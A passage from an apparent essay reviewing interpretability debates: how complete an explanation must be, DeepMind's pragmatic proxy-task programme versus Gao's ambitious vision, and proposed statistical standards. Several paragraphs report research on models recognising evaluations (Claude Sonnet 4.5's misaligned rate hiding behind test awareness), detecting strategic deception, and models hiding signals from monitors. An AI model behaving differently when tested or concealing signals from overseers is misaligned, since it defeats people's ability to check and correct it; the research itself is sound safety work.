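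The reasoning is that even simple models do well on most text. Suppose, with invented figures, that a trivial baseline has a loss of 7, an advanced model 2.0 and its weaker predecessor 2.1. An explanation that recovers 90% of the advanced model's improvement over the baseline has a loss of 2.5, which is worse than the predecessor's. For GPT-4, Greenblatt estimated that recovering less than 98% would mean falling to the level of GPT-3.5. The explanation might cover grammar and common phrases but nothing that the advanced model does better than its predecessor. If the danger comes from new abilities, the explanation could miss all of it.

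Nanda found this compelling but resisted the conclusion. He thought that the better model's advantage, where it matters for safety, comes mostly from a few crucial places where it is right and the weaker model is wrong, rather than from being 1% better everywhere. He also suspected that some of the lost performance comes from ablations pushing the model into unnatural states, rather than from a mechanism the explanation has missed. He expected models to be big stacks of boring heuristics that interact in complicated ways, which would make 99% very hard to reach. He cited the copy suppression account of head 10.7, which covers 77% of the head's effect, as the best example of explaining a component on all text. The reply was that the standard might have to be "many nines of reliability".

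The 99% argument is usually used to call for more ambitious explanations, but it also supports some narrow work. Easy predictions dominate the average on a broad mixture of text, but not on questions that only a larger model can answer. Nanda therefore suggested finding a circuit that preserves 80% of a large model's advantage over a small one on, for example, hard exam questions. Shlegeris expected him to fail but encouraged him to try, because the outcome would bear directly on their disagreement. A narrow distribution chosen this way focuses the test on the behaviour that is hardest to explain, whereas researchers have usually chosen tasks that GPT-2 small can do.

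In a comment on the dialogue, Sam Marks described a case where a partial explanation could help precisely because the data are narrow. Suppose a model has one feature for "this is true" and another for "humans believe this", and the two agree on every statement people know how to label. A classifier trained on those labels could learn either one. Someone with a rough understanding of the model might notice that one feature depends on others related to social reasoning, or might accept a statement only when both features agree. Marks cited work in which researchers ablated attention heads in an image classifier that seemed to respond to misleading cues. The classifier then generalised as they wanted, and the method required neither better labels nor an explanation of 99% of the model.

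John Wentworth agreed with the demand for high precision but thought it could apply to smaller claims. He considered it useful to discover that a few variables almost completely determine some part of a model's behaviour, even without a full account of the mechanism. Rohin Shah replied that circuit researchers already look for this, and that with existing methods they reach 99% only by including a large fraction of the model. Shah guessed that this is because models are messy, whereas Wentworth blamed the methods.

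### The pragmatic programme

By 2025 Nanda had moved closer to Shlegeris's position. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with him that year, reported that Nanda thought the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead. In December, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team wanted to measure progress by "proxy tasks", which are objective tests on current models that stand in for a real safety goal.

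Its work on sparse autoencoders was a large part of the reason. The team spent much of 2024 on them and improved scores such as loss recovered at a given sparsity, but couldn't say what the improvements meant. A perfect score would have been excellent but seemed unrealistic, and nobody knew how much error was acceptable. The team learned more from testing specific predictions. For example, it had expected classifiers built on a few autoencoder features to generalise better out of distribution, but they mostly didn't.

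The post's main example of success is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%, apparently because it had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers computed a direction for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. They learned that the 0% was misleading even though they understood very little about how the model recognises a test.

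Downstream tasks do not, however, remove the problem of narrow inputs, because a proxy task is itself a limited set of inputs, and a method can pass it for reasons that don't apply elsewhere. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit statements like "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such statements but miss strategic deception. The team recommends asking how a method could do well on the proxy without achieving the real goal, and what happens on a different distribution. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* calls relying on a chosen downstream metric a basic flaw in the programme. That goes too far, since a faithfulness score is also a metric on chosen inputs, but a team that switches from one to the other still has to test on new inputs.

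The two kinds of test also overlap, because the team accepts falsifiable predictions as proxy tasks. Examples include predicting that a minimal change to a prompt will stop a model from acting deceptively, or using an explanation to build an adversarial example. The prediction that long nested lists would make a bracket-closing circuit fail would also qualify.

### The ambitious reply

Leo Gao, who worked on that circuit at OpenAI, defended the older goal in the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). He argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working. Future systems will probably differ greatly from current ones, so a fix that happens to work today may break without warning. Olah wants explanations that hold out of distribution for a similar reason.

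Gao accepts much of the evidence behind Shlegeris's pessimism, and even writes that existing techniques score exactly zero on the strongest available metrics. But Gao takes this to mean that researchers have room to improve. They can use weaker tests for now and replace them with stronger ones as explanations get better, provided that the field learns to value rigour over impressive-looking circuits.

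GPT-2's circuit for names has 1,664 channels (26 attention heads of 64 each) and doesn't explain the MLP layers. In Gao's sparse models, circuits for roughly similar behaviours have about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison somewhat favours Gao's models, because they were trained to be interpretable and GPT-2 was not. Gao guesses that the techniques can be extended to existing models, but Google DeepMind sees no sign that training models to be interpretable will become cheap enough for the most advanced ones.

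One critic replied that no person could fully understand a large model, because it contains too much detail about the world. Answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the model that might change the answer. The critic added that accepting less certainty might as well be called pragmatic. Another commenter defended ambitious work, arguing that pragmatic methods find a signal and then optimise against it, which gives models an incentive to hide it. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected to asking for a plan of impact in advance, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have provided one.

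A mathematician asked Gao whether researchers could cover all the relevant inputs with small regions, each with a valid explanation, even if no single explanation holds everywhere. The circuits that Rai and colleagues found for different variants of a task suggest this might be possible. If so, narrow explanations would be part of the final answer rather than just practice for it. But researchers would also need to know which region, if any, a new input belongs to, which is close to the problem ARC is trying to solve.

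The two programmes remain distinct. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats them as two of six research orientations, with different goals and assumptions.

### Proposed standards

Some researchers would keep explanations as the goal and change what counts as evidence for them. In *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that a scientific theory should correctly predict data nobody has seen yet and extend beyond the observations it was designed to explain. They find most AI research too descriptive by that standard. They add that circuit studies are also narrow because most examine a single model, often at a single point in its training. An explanation can hold on every input and still be an accident of one training run. They therefore want researchers to study how training produces a mechanism,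 and to predict a model's properties before training ends.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats the problem as a statistical one. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to human emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Interpretability has produced similar results. In the paper's test on 300 film reviews, a simple classifier could predict better than chance whether a review was positive, using the activations of a BERT model that had random weights and so had learned nothing about films or sentiment.

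One proposed remedy is to also run every method on a suitable control, such as the same network with random weights or a partly trained version, and to count a finding only if it is clearly stronger in the real model. This would catch some of the errors in interpreting neurons from the sentences that activate them most, where random directions looked as meaningful as neurons. It would do little about explanations checked only on narrow inputs. The circuit for names would easily beat a random network on its own templates, but it would still stop matching GPT-2 when "Mary" occurs twice. The researchers who proposed these controls call them a low bar.

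They consider it a more fundamental problem that the evidence often fits several incompatible explanations equally well. These explanations can differ by any amount on new inputs. For example, "odd" and "above 5" give different answers for the number 8. If the ambiguity arises because the method allows too many descriptions, researchers can restrict the kinds of explanation they will accept, for example by requiring simplicity. If it arises because several parts of the network are each sufficient for the behaviour, researchers need more targeted interventions to tell those parts apart.

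*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends that researchers state in advance what an explanation is for. The statement would specify the input distribution, the questions about the network that the explanation should answer and how often each kind comes up, the form an explanation may take, and the measure of error. For the circuit in GPT-2 small, it would include 15 templates in which exactly one name is repeated, interventions on attention heads, and the difference between two logits. Readers could then see that it does not cover prompts where both names occur twice, or whether the next word should be "them".
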